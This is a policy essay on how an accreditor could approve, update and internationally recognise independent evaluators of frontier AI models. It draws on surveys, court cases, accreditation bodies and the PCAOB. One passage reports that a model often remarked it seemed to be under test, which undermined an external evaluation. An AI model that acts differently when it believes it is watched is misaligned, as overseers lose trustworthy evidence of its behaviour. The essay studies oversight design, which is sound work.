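An accreditor's decisions need more procedure when they have greater legal effect, because mistakes do more harm. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told courts to weigh three things when deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires: the private interest at stake, the chance of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards.

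Suppose a full hearing costs $50,000 and shows that one revocation in ten was a mistake. If losing a voluntary designation costs an evaluator $100,000 in business, each hearing saves an average of only $10,000, so a short written review would be enough. If losing a compulsory licence costs $5 million, each hearing saves an average of $500,000, which justifies holding one. The calculation leaves out the harm a bad evaluator could do while its appeal is pending, so the accreditor also needs the power to suspend it quickly.

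A bill introduced in the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have required anyone acting as an IVO in the state to have a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency. The law that eventually passed only ordered a study. If the study favours a framework for IVOs, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and whether that agency, or any other, could run it.

Kalkar and colleagues propose the safest rule for courts, which is to treat evaluators' findings as evidence rather than verdicts. A judge could then give weight to an accredited evaluator's report and still hear the other side's expert explain what was wrong with it. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have made the accreditor's mistakes much more serious, because it offered developers a legal defence based on certification.

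### What the surveys asked

The most directly relevant survey is Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), prepared for the Virginia study. Respondents thought IVOs were useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI, where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight fell short. They rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. They also judged that combining IVOs with other mechanisms would catch real harms at least as well as using IVOs alone.

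Kalkar and colleagues, who summarise these results, don't give the number of respondents or the full questions, so the results are best read as the views of some informed people. Virginia State University's *Center for Responsible AI (CRAI)* also names Gabriella Waters, one of Kalkar's co-authors, as director of the centre that produced the survey.

Polls of the public show much broader support, though for vaguer ideas. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 86 per cent favoured requiring AI developers to "meet independent safety standards", even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were against. The question did not mention evaluators or who should approve them. In the same poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

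Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* describes IVOs as groups of experts, independent of industry, that check AI systems against criteria for safety and accountability. Government would authorise them, and companies would take part voluntarily. Drawing on a national survey and focus groups, it reports that 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of the framework and 17 per cent a negative one. Fathom's summary gives no sample size. If respondents heard a similar description of IVOs, the result is not surprising, since few people object to independent experts.

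Fathom also has an interest in the answer. It sponsored SB 813, hoped to become a certifier itself, and welcomed Virginia's law as a step towards the same framework (Fathom, 2026). It says it takes no donations from corporations, which would remove one conflict of interest, but it still has a stake in the policy. To its credit, Fathom's *AI Governance* warns that ordinary polls tend to find easy agreement on abstract principles and don't show what people would give up for them.

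Other pollsters have found similar support, so Fathom's interest probably doesn't explain all of its result. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 per cent of 1,690 adults surveyed in July favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Forty-three per cent thought industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit companies, while 9 per cent thought they mainly protected the public. According to Gallup, 72 per cent want independent experts to conduct safety tests, while 54 per cent want the government to make the rules for AI companies.

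These figures suggest that an accreditor run by AI companies would start with little public trust. They don't show whether people would prefer UKAS or ANAB, a government institute or a new body. To find out, a pollster would have to describe all three, including their costs and weaknesses, and make respondents choose.

### Independence from elected politicians

The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear law means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. *Slaughter* arose after President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without any of the causes listed in the commission's founding law.

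*Loper Bright* would matter if, for example, a law required an agency to license "independent" evaluators and the agency refused one that relied on donations from a developer's employees. A judge could decide that "independent" meant only that the developer did not own the evaluator. But Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion under the decision, and courts still defer to agencies on many questions of fact. Congress could therefore direct the accreditor to define independence, and could limit what the accreditor may consider.

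*Slaughter* is a bigger problem for a new federal commission, because its members could not count on fixed terms to protect them from removal by the president. It matters less for CAISI, whose director would have no fixed term under the Great American AI Act, and it doesn't apply to state agencies or UKAS. Even before *Slaughter*, PCAOB members had little protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC could remove them at will. The SEC replaced most of the board in January 2026.

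The federation's proposed clearinghouse would keep testing out of government, but a president who could influence other agencies could probably influence the clearinghouse too. American courts generally expect a government agency to keep authority over a private body that helps apply federal law, so handing the whole job to a private accreditor wouldn't fully solve the problem either. An agency could rely on ANAB's findings about competence, but would need the power to reject them.

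Supporters of elected control can reply that independence is not always good. Science cannot settle some of an accreditor's choices, such as which risks to cover and how many weak evaluators to accept in order to have enough evaluators. Supporters can argue that if unelected officials make these choices badly, voters should be able to replace the people responsible, and that a small group of specialists with the same view of AI has no better claim to make the choices.

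That is a good argument for letting politicians set the criteria but a poor one for letting them decide on individual applicants. Voters can reasonably decide through their representatives that evaluators must be able to test for biological risks, but they have no useful view on whether a particular laboratory's grader is biased. A politician who intervenes in an individual case is more likely to be helping a friend or punishing a critic than carrying out the public's wishes.

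*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 67 per cent of American adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These results don't settle the dispute, since an unpopular president still has a mandate, but they suggest that people want government to act without much trusting the politicians who would be in charge. That is a reason to write down the limits of those politicians' role.

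### The unpublished testing framework

In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. An executive order of 2 June had called for the framework within 60 days. It was to define which models were eligible for review, and developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that went to Washington to review the draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

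The framework concerns models, not evaluators, but an accreditor that copied this approach would fail several of the checks above. Without seeing the criteria, a rejected evaluator could not show that the accreditor had misapplied them. Outside experts could not point out a bad test, and companies that had seen the draft would have an advantage over the others.

Some secrecy is justified. Publishing the exact tasks in a biology test could help people misuse a model, and publishing the problems planted to test evaluators would make them useless as an exam. An accreditor can keep those secret and still publish the skills it tests, the pass mark, the conflict rules and the appeals procedure. If a government institute became the accreditor, the law should require it to publish these, so that publication would not depend on which administration was in power.

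### Attacks on evaluators' beliefs and ties

In September 2026, people at METR and some other evaluators came under attack for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported research on catastrophic risks from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. METR has also said that it takes no funding from frontier developers.

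An accreditor should treat complaints about an evaluator's personal ties differently from complaints about membership of a movement. If someone at the evaluator has a spouse on the board of a developer's foundation, that is a specific conflict of interest, and the accreditor can require the evaluator to disclose it and assign someone else to future work on that company. Membership of effective altruism is much weaker evidence of bias, because people in the movement work for AI companies as well as criticising them. Excluding evaluators for one set of beliefs would also give the next government a precedent for excluding them for another.

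The worry behind the attack still deserves an answer, because evaluators might see danger in an ambiguous result or dismiss it depending on how dangerous they already believe AI is. Kalkar and colleagues say that people can have views and still be neutral, as long as those views don't decide the findings in advance. They want more research on political and ideological conflicts, which are harder to identify than financial ones.

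Tests can already measure part of the effect of an evaluator's beliefs. An evaluator whose beliefs make it too ready to find danger should raise more false alarms than others on models with no planted problems, and one whose beliefs make it too relaxed should miss more of the planted ones. Evaluators can also record before testing which results would count as dangerous, which would make it harder to move the threshold after seeing the result. Kalkar and colleagues' requirement for a written plan would allow this.

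Performance tests can't show whether evaluators are asking the right questions. If nearly all evaluators worry about the same few catastrophes, each could pass every test while the whole field overlooked another risk. Elected officials and affected people have their strongest claim to a say in choosing these questions, and the accreditor should publish their advice and its reasons for following or rejecting it.

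## Keeping accreditation current as models and methods change

An accreditor's criteria can be out of date even if they are fair and public. Developers may release several models in the time it takes to assess one evaluator, and a test that worked on one model may reveal little about another released a few months later.

### Twenty-three months and twelve models

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, came out on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). BSI announced the first UKAS accreditation under it on 17 November 2025, 23 months later. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's releases at about two months. At that rate, each lab would have had 11 or 12 releases between those dates.

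Anthropic's record fits the estimate. The tracking site endoflife.date lists 12 Claude models released on nine dates in those 23 months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company had retired three of them, Claude Sonnet 3 and two versions of Sonnet 3.5, before UKAS accredited anyone.

Releases have since become more frequent. Anthropic released Claude models on 12 dates between 5 February and 9 November 2026, on average 25 days apart. At that rate, there would be about 28 release dates in 23 months, although some of the models were small and an evaluator of catastrophic risks might reasonably skip them.

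UKAS's 23 months isn't typical of general accreditation bodies. Schellman (2024) announced its ANAB accreditation under the same standard on 24 September 2024, nine months after the standard was published. Both figures include the one-time work of setting up a new programme, and a new Claude model has little effect on a certifier's ability to audit a company's procedures. But both figures count only from the standard's publication, and ISO standards commonly take around three years to write.

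For frontier AI, how fast an accreditor can react after approving an evaluator matters more. Its speed depends on what has gone out of date.

### Results, methods and people

An evaluation result can become outdated even if the developer never retrains the model. In guidance from its first year, the AI Security Institute listed changes that would ideally prompt new tests. A developer might connect the model to web search or let customers fine-tune it, or an outsider might publish better agent software or a new way around the safeguards. An accreditor can require evaluators to state in every report which changes would make the result unreliable.

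Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluation method may stop being valid even for a system that hasn't changed, for instance because new evidence shows that the method misses some behaviour. They leave open how often evaluators should update their methods and how an accreditor could tell that an evaluator was falling behind.

Skills are harder to monitor. Someone who was excellent at eliciting chatbots' capabilities in 2024 may never have run a team of agents for several days. A small evaluator can also lose a skill suddenly if its only good biologist leaves to join a developer. Kalkar and colleagues want individual evaluators to recertify periodically, and give the example of a privacy qualification that people renew every two years. Two years covers about 12 model releases, which seems too long for elicitation but is probably fine for statistics.

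An accreditor that treats every change in models and methods as the same problem will overreact. A new version of a model is a reason to repeat the evaluation, but not to reassess the evaluator's contracts. Similarly, a test that has stopped working doesn't prove that its designers are incompetent.

### Methods that have stopped working

Some hacking tests have already become too easy to measure how capable new models are. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations, including Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. If one model solves 39 of a test's 40 tasks and its successor solves all 40, their scores are almost the same, even if the successor could also solve far harder tasks.

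A saturated test is still good evidence that a model can hack, but it no longer supports claims about the upper limit of the model's ability. The accreditor should therefore keep the test in the evaluator's scope but narrow the claim attached to it.

Models that recognise tests are also harder to evaluate. Apollo Research had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment. In preliminary testing, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantially more work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made similar remarks in 2025. Apollo was right to hold back, and an accreditor should make sure that an evaluator loses nothing by doing so. A contract that paid only for a finished assessment would give the evaluator a reason to write one anyway.

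Other methods stop working because of routine product changes. The AI Security Institute's elicitation techniques included adjusting a model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. Since Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, Anthropic's public interface has returned an error on new models if a user changes this setting from its default. An evaluator whose validated procedure specifies another temperature can't follow it on those models without special access. Changing one line would fix the procedure, but under a strictly fixed scope the evaluator might have to go back to the accreditor before making the change.

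### Letting evaluators change their own tests

General accreditation bodies can already accommodate changing methods by granting a flexible scope. A fixed scope lists specific tests, while a flexible scope covers a type of test and lets the evaluator add or alter versions of it without a new assessment each time. Under the UKAS (2019) policy, a laboratory that measures a range of pesticides in soil could add another pesticide to that range, but it would have to apply for an extension before introducing a new analytical technique.

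For the hacking test, a flexible scope could cover harder tasks, better tools for the agent and a different temperature setting. It shouldn't cover a study of how much a model helps human hackers, because recruiting and comparing groups of people takes different skills.

Suppose models start to solve nearly all of an evaluator's tasks. Its staff write 40 harder ones, confirm that human experts can solve them, and run the old and new sets on the same model. A person the evaluator has authorised to approve changes signs off the new version. The evaluator adds it to a list that customers can see and informs UKAS within an agreed period. UKAS can ask for the validation records before its next visit. If the evaluator's controls have failed, UKAS can suspend flexibility for that activity, end it, or suspend the whole accreditation. The evaluator must also tell affected customers in writing that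 their reports fell outside its accredited scope.

Comparing the old and new sets requires a model that stays available. Requests to a retired Claude model fail. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, but it acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. An open-weight model would be safer because the evaluator can keep its own copy.

A flexible scope risks letting an evaluator approve its own mistakes, or a weaker test that its clients prefer. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell what the accreditation covers. According to Swedac's *Accreditation with flexible scope*, the Swedish accreditor lets approved organisations add methods without notice and examines the changes afterwards, so the scope on Swedac's website doesn't always match the organisation's own list.

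An accreditor could reasonably refuse frontier evaluators a flexible scope, even though these evaluators need one more than most laboratories do. European Accreditation's *EA Requirements for the Accreditation of Flexible Scopes* (2023) tells accreditors to consider how well they know the work, and warns that in emerging fields the necessary competence "may not yet be fully known".

UKAS may start a new applicant on a fixed scope and review several examples of changes before granting a flexible one. This would suit frontier AI evaluators, provided the fixed period ended after perhaps three sound changes and didn't last a full four-year cycle.

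### Expiry dates and provisional approval

A flexible scope relies on the evaluator to notice that a test is out of date, whereas an expiry date forces a review. If a lab released a model every two months, UKAS's four-year cycle would span about 24 releases. That may be acceptable for checking an evaluator's complaints procedure, but approval of a particular test should probably lapse after six months or a year.

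Short expiry dates can overload the accreditor. If ten evaluators each have five approved tests and every approval lapses after six months, the accreditor has 100 renewals a year. Five full-time assessors could spend about 11 working days on each, which might be enough to rerun a test on a reference model and read the records. If two assessors left, the other three would be tempted to renew approvals without checking them closely.

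Provisional designation lets an evaluator start work before there is enough evidence for full approval. This suits a new field, but a provisional designation can easily become permanent. By the time it expires, developers and courts may depend on the evaluator, and the accreditor may not want to upset them. The rules should make the designation lapse automatically unless the evaluator passes a stated test, and should allow at most one extension.

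### Reassessing after an event

Reassessment can also follow an event instead of a set date. An evaluator might lose a key specialist, or someone might discover a serious problem that the evaluator had missed. UKAS already requires organisations with flexible scopes to report changes among the staff who develop and authorise their methods.

For a model, the obvious event is a new release or a major change. Developers and evaluators will argue about what counts as major, because a developer can describe a large change as a minor update and an evaluator paid for each assessment has a reason to classify more changes as major. The accreditor should publish examples in advance and let a third party, such as the fund that assigns evaluators, settle disputes.

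Testing every release thoroughly would also take many people. In the personal newsletter *The Release Clock*, Segreto counts 23 flagship releases from seven labs in the first half of 2026. If one type of test took a team two weeks per release, evaluators would need 46 team-weeks in a 26-week period, or nearly two teams working full time on that test alone.

In its early work, the AI Security Institute started with light, automated tests, which took one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. It tested more intensively only if the results were surprising or concerning, and acknowledged that the light tests might miss something. An accreditor that allowed this approach should also require evaluators to run in-depth tests on a random sample of the models whose light test results seemed unremarkable.

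### Retesting every three months

AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents that Desai describes, requires quarterly tests. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's glossary entry, a certificate lasts 12 months but becomes invalid without these tests. At the 2026 rate, even a three-month interval would include three or four Claude release dates.

Frequent retesting can make evaluators too close to their clients. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a process in which AIUC's team helps a client fix gaps and then runs the technical tests itself, before an independent audit. A ban on evaluators selling fixes to the companies they test would prohibit this arrangement.

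An accreditor could use the same timetable without the repairs, by giving each evaluator two or three planted problems a quarter. After two years it would have about 20 results for each evaluator, which is enough, based on the earlier figures, to tell a weak evaluator from a strong one. But some of those results would be two years old, and the people who produced them might have left. The accreditor should give recent results more weight, even though this makes its estimate less precise.

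### What to leave out of the statute

A legislature can put the purpose and limits of the scheme in the statute and leave the technical criteria to the accreditor, since it can't amend the law every time a benchmark becomes too easy. California's SB 813 does roughly this, whereas the draft Great American AI Act sets out in some detail what an IVO's plan must contain.

An accreditor that can easily rewrite its criteria can also easily weaken them, perhaps after developers lobby it. Having the law refer to an outside standard doesn't remove the problem. A law that automatically adopts each new edition gives a standards committee power over who qualifies, while a law that names one dated edition may require evaluators to follow it long after their profession has abandoned it.

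Conflict-of-interest rules, publication duties and rights of appeal belong in the statute, because new models don't make them obsolete. Task lists, pass marks and elicitation procedures belong in rules that the accreditor can change, as long as it publishes every change and the reasons for it.

### How each accreditor changes a criterion

| | Who must agree | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
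| General accreditation body | Its own management for an internal rule; other accreditors for a regional one; national standards bodies for an ISO standard | 9 to 23 months from a new standard to a first accreditation; 13 months for a European rule to take effect after approval |
| Government AI institute | Its leadership for its own tests; usually public consultation for binding licensing criteria | It revises its own tests routinely, but has no record with licensing criteria |
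| Dedicated oversight body | Its board, and often a parent regulator | 22 months for one PCAOB standard, from proposal to SEC approval |

General accreditation bodies are quickest when they write their own rules. ANAB accredited Schellman the year before the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems, which shows that an accreditor doesn't have to wait for international agreement. Regional rules take longer. In November 2023, European Accreditation approved its current requirements for flexible scopes, which help laboratories update their methods quickly. The requirements took effect 13 months later, in December 2024, mostly because of a deliberate one-year transition.

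A government institute can change its own tests whenever its staff see reason to, and the AI Security Institute said in its first year that it did so routinely. An institute would lose some of that freedom if it began licensing evaluators. American agencies, for example, generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before making it binding. A voluntary scheme could move faster, but no institute appears to have changed an accreditation criterion yet, so the only guide to how quickly one would do so is its speed at testing models.

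The PCAOB proposed a new standard for accounting firms' quality controls in November 2022 and adopted it in May 2024, and the SEC approved it that September. In 2025 the board postponed the start date by a year, to December 2026. An AI oversight body would have far fewer firms to consult, so it could probably move faster, but a parent regulator's approval would still add months. California's agency has until January 2028 to write its first criteria.

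### The case for slow procedure

Defenders of slow procedure can reply that some of this delay is useful. Evaluators hire staff and build test systems to meet an accreditor's criteria, and they will be reluctant to invest if the criteria can change in a week. A minister annoyed by a critical report could also add a requirement that only the evaluator that wrote it fails to meet. Consultation gives others a chance to notice and object, and it catches honest mistakes. CAISI's changes of name, leadership and mission make political interference more than a theoretical worry.

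This argument is strong for rules on who may be an evaluator. A new limit on donations from developers' employees, for instance, should come with consultation and a transition period. The argument is much weaker for decisions about whether a test still works. An evaluator whose main product is a saturated benchmark would gain from a year of consultation, but anyone relying on its reports in the meantime could be misled.

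The accreditor could therefore have a narrow power to act at once when it has good evidence that a method no longer supports a claim. It could order every evaluator using that method to say so in its reports. The order couldn't take away anyone's accreditation, and it would lapse after six months unless the accreditor had consulted on it and confirmed it. If only one evaluator used the method, the order could still be a disguised attack on that evaluator, so the evaluator should be able to get a decision from an independent technical panel within a few weeks.

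## Getting accredited evaluations accepted in other countries

An accreditor usually has authority in one country, but governments elsewhere may want evidence about the same model. Each government can rely on an evaluation done abroad or ask for its own.

If ten countries each wanted a two-week hacking test and the developer could support only one team at a time, the tests would take 20 weeks. A developer that released models as often as Anthropic did in 2026 would have five or six more release dates in that time.

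Repeating an evaluation with different evaluators also exposes secrets to more people. A thorough evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards and details of how the safeguards work. If eight people at each evaluator see this material, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak is about 8 per cent with one evaluator and 55 per cent with ten. The 1 per cent is invented, but the risk grows with the number of people whatever the true figure is.

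A second evaluation can still be worthwhile, because it may catch something the first one missed. But a country should not have to order one just because it has no way of trusting the first.

### Competence, results and tolerable risk

If a British evaluator accredited by UKAS reports that a new model solved 30 per cent of its hacking tasks, a Japanese regulator might accept that the evaluator is competent but still have the test repeated. Or it might also accept the 30 per cent figure. Either way, it could still disagree with the British government about whether a model with that score is safe enough to release, because Japan's power companies may be easier to attack than Britain's, or Japan's voters may be more cautious.

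Trade agreements make the same distinction. The 1998 *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* between the United States and the EU lets each side's approved bodies assess products for the other's market, but it does not entail "mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations". An American laboratory can test a product for sale in Europe, but must test it against European rules.

A country can also have good reasons to recognise an evaluator as competent without accepting all its results. Adan and colleagues report that in a joint exercise by government AI institutes in July 2025, automated judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya, for example, could reasonably accept a British evaluator's English results and ask for further tests in Kiswahili.

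### How accreditation bodies recognise each other

General accreditation bodies already have an established way to get their work accepted abroad. A team of accreditors from other countries evaluates an accreditor against ISO/IEC 17011, and a regional group then decides whether to admit it as a signatory to a mutual recognition arrangement. The Asia Pacific group's procedure, APAC (2026), includes a panel to review the evaluation and rules for suspending or withdrawing recognition. The regional groups are also evaluated. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), which evaluates UKAS, was due to be evaluated in the second half of 2026.

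An accreditor becomes a signatory for particular activities. EA (2026) reports that 44 of its 47 members are signatories, more than 40 of them for testing but only 15 for accrediting producers of reference materials. An AI scheme that relied on reference models or outside organisers of proficiency tests would also need recognition for those activities.

EA scheduled 21 peer evaluations for 2026, including an extraordinary one of Montenegro's accreditor, so members continue to be reviewed after they are recognized. But the findings are hard for outsiders to use. APAC (2021), the Asia Pacific arrangement, requires members to keep what they learn in peer evaluations confidential, so a foreign regulator might never find out whether the evaluation team looked at an accreditor's AI work.

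### What signatories owe each other

Signatories to the European agreement accept each other's accreditations as equivalent (EA, 2022). Hong Kong's accreditation service, HKAS, explains in its *FAQ / Information* that, in practice, its partners will treat reports that carry its endorsement as having the same technical validity as their own.

These promises bind accreditors, not governments. If UKAS accredited a hacking evaluator, ANAB would have to treat the evaluator's reports as technically equal to those of a laboratory ANAB had accredited itself, but California's Government Operations Agency would not have to accept them. Even among accreditors the commitment is fairly soft. In Lithuania's signature sheet, Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026), the signatory agrees to follow the terms "to the best of our ability".

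Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS (2026), explains that the arrangement leads to mutual recognition only where a country's law refers to it or a voluntary scheme includes it by contract. A regulator can add that reference in one sentence. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers a model clause that accepts results from bodies whose accreditor is a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope".

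California could use that clause in its rules for IVOs, but the rules should also name the AI tests that an evaluator must have in its own scope. For testing, an accreditor's recognised scope may list only "ISO/IEC 17025", a standard that also covers laboratories that test drinking water.

### One global network since January 2026

Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the worldwide arrangements for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran those for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both on 1 January 2026 and combined their arrangements into one. Existing recognition continues, and Global ACI expects the ILAC and IAF marks to remain in use until at least 2029. UKAS (2026) says Global ACI brings together accreditation bodies and other interested parties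 from 142 countries.

The merger helps evaluators a little. One that both tests models and audits developers can now point foreign customers to a single arrangement.

Germany did not join at once. Its accreditation advisory board advised against joining in early 2025, according to DAkkS's *German Accreditation Advisory Board*. EU law forbids national accreditors to operate for profit, and the board thought the new organisation's statutes did not rule out profit clearly enough. DAkkS's *Possible agreement between GLOBAC and 41 WTO Member States* reports that lawyers from several countries agreed on changes by the end of November. DAkkS declared its intention to join a month later. In April 2026 it was still attending meetings as an observer, and the final decision was up to the economics ministry.

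The revised constitution that EA's members discussed in May 2026 gives national law precedence over Global ACI's requirements. European support probably depended on this provision. A government can therefore still override the arrangement for frontier AI, for example by requiring evaluators to be domestic companies.

### Whether the arrangement covers tests of AI models

Formally, the arrangement already covers AI evaluations, because it applies to testing under ISO/IEC 17025 in general and has no separate list of permitted subjects. It covers reports from the Korean laboratory that KOLAS accredited to test how well models classify items, since KOLAS is a signatory for testing. It would also cover a test of a model's hacking ability as soon as any signatory for testing accredited a laboratory to run it.

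That makes recognition quick, but other countries would be recognising something nobody had properly checked, because peer evaluators also have little experience of AI. EA held a workshop on AI in May 2026, but it was about how accreditors could use AI themselves. Hong Kong's partners promise to treat its reports like their own, but most have no AI test reports to compare them with.

Competent laboratories can also produce results that are not comparable. IAF's *Scopes* calls certificates "equally reliable" when the certifiers meet the same standard, and "equivalent" when the certified products or systems do too. Two competent laboratories testing the same AI model could report success rates of 30 and 60 per cent because one set harder tasks. Their reports would be equally reliable, but a regulator could not substitute one for the other until the laboratories used the same tasks or tested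 a shared reference model.

For certifiers, the arrangement is more detailed and can name specific standards. IAF's list, which it archived when it closed, includes standards for information security, food safety and welding inspectors, but none for AI. In April 2026, Global ACI approved additions for Europe covering wholesale food and the carbon footprints of products. A month later, EA's *Resolutions of the 60th General Assembly* (2026) put forward four more standards for consideration, including one published in 2025 for certifiers of privacy management systems, but not ISO/IEC 42006, its AI counterpart from the same year.

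BSI obtained three accreditations for certifying AI management systems, although one would have been enough if every customer accepted it. It presumably did so because it expects some customers to prefer a local accreditor, though having three is also good advertising.

Adding a new activity properly can take years, as it has for biobanks, which store biological samples for research. The international standard for them appeared in 2018. EA had trained evaluators and a working system by 2023, and its members agreed to go ahead in May 2025. UKAS and several other accreditors underwent evaluations for biobanking in the first half of 2026. The European arrangement will start once at least two members pass, but as of June 2026 it had not started.

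Frontier AI testing doesn't yet have even a published standard. A regulator that wants to accept foreign evaluators before there is one could approve a few foreign accreditors itself, after checking who assesses AI for them. UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States would be sensible first choices, since both belong to the global arrangement. They could give the evaluators they accredit the same planted problems and publish the results side by side. A British regulator would then know how an American evaluator had performed, which is better evidence than knowing that its accreditor signed the arrangement after a peer evaluation of its general procedures.

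### The network of government AI institutes

Government AI institutes have their own international network, but its members don't appear to have agreed to accept each other's evaluators. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

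Its main joint work has been the three testing exercises mentioned earlier. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and the third tested AI agents. According to UK AISI, the exercises aimed to refine testing practices, so they did not settle whose results members should accept.

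The exercises give some idea of which institutes could vouch for evaluators. Adan and colleagues found that Australia ran independent tests in both of the later exercises, and that France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests in the third. Neither Canada nor Kenya is documented as having helped run models in any of the three. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain the difference, and the records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

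An institute that has not run models in a joint exercise may still be good at judging evaluators, but its partners would have less evidence that it is. The network could collect that evidence fairly cheaply by running a frozen-model proficiency test among its members. Members whose results agreed would have some basis for trusting each other's assessments of private evaluators.

In July 2026 the network published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which covers matters such as defining the aims of an evaluation and choosing suitable tests. Shared guidance makes acceptance easier because a regulator can see which practices a foreign evaluator should have followed. However, the document only gives advice about testing and does not require regulators to accept anyone's work.

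A duty to accept other countries' accredited evaluations would need an agreement between governments, and such agreements depend on politics. CAISI (2026) described a "preliminary consensus" among network members on automated evaluation, and promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network. That is normal for a government body, but a foreign evaluator may wonder whether CAISI would judge it only on its tests. Agreements can also take a long time to work. The 1998 US–EU agreement included a part on inspecting drug factories, which came into operation only after the two sides rewrote it in 2017.

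Institutes do have one advantage over private accreditors. Close allies already share classified information, so AISI could explain to its American or Australian counterparts why it had refused to accredit a biology evaluator. UKAS could not give ANAB that kind of explanation. This would work only for a small group of countries, and the others would have to trust the group's decisions.

### The PCAOB's inspections in China

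A dedicated oversight body starts with no foreign partners and may have to inspect evaluators abroad itself. The PCAOB has done inspections abroad on a large scale, because it also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It has gained access to firms in more than 50 countries, sometimes by inspecting jointly with the local regulator. The more independent and rigorous a foreign regulator is, the more the PCAOB's rules let it rely on that regulator's work.

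For years, China's government refused to allow full inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong, arguing that they would infringe its sovereignty and that audit papers could contain state secrets. American investors therefore relied on audits that the board could not check. A 2013 agreement let the board request papers for investigations, but not inspect firms routinely.

Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in 2020. As the Congressional Research Service's *Private Sector* (2025) explains, the act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to identify companies whose auditors the board could not inspect, and to suspend trading in their shares after three years, which Congress later cut to two. In August 2022, with well over a hundred Chinese companies at risk of losing their American listings, the Chinese authorities signed an agreement giving the board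 access.

More than 30 of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing eight audits by two firms, and found serious deficiencies in seven. Eight audits are too few to judge a whole profession by, and inspectors often pick risky ones, but the result suggests that the years without inspections hurt audit quality.

The threat to trading probably mattered more than any argument about the quality of the board's work. An American oversight body for AI could use a similar threat, because few developers would give up the American market to protect an evaluator's files. An oversight body in Kenya or Portugal could not use that threat. The threat is also weaker for open-weight models, since people can keep downloading copies after a government bans the official release.

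Secrecy would also be harder to overcome. An evaluator's files might show how to bypass a model's safeguards, or how closely a harmless stand-in resembles a real weapon. Britain could reasonably refuse to let foreign inspectors take such files home. The inspectors could read them in Britain alongside a British authority, and report only whether the evidence supported the evaluator's conclusion. An AI oversight body would do well to negotiate this before its first foreign inspection, while neither side has a particular evaluator to defend.

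### Breast implants and Europe's certifiers

Countries can also be too quick to accept each other's certifications. In the European Union, private certifiers known as notified bodies approve many medical devices before sale. Under the rules in force until 2021, each country designated and supervised its own notified bodies. A manufacturer could choose a notified body in any member country, and the certificate was valid throughout the Union, so a patient in Spain might depend on how carefully another country supervised its certifiers.

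The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland for its breast implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone. Several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants.

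PIP's founder went to prison for fraud, and TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too. Courts have disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the old law to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or read business records, but they had to act on signs that something was wrong.

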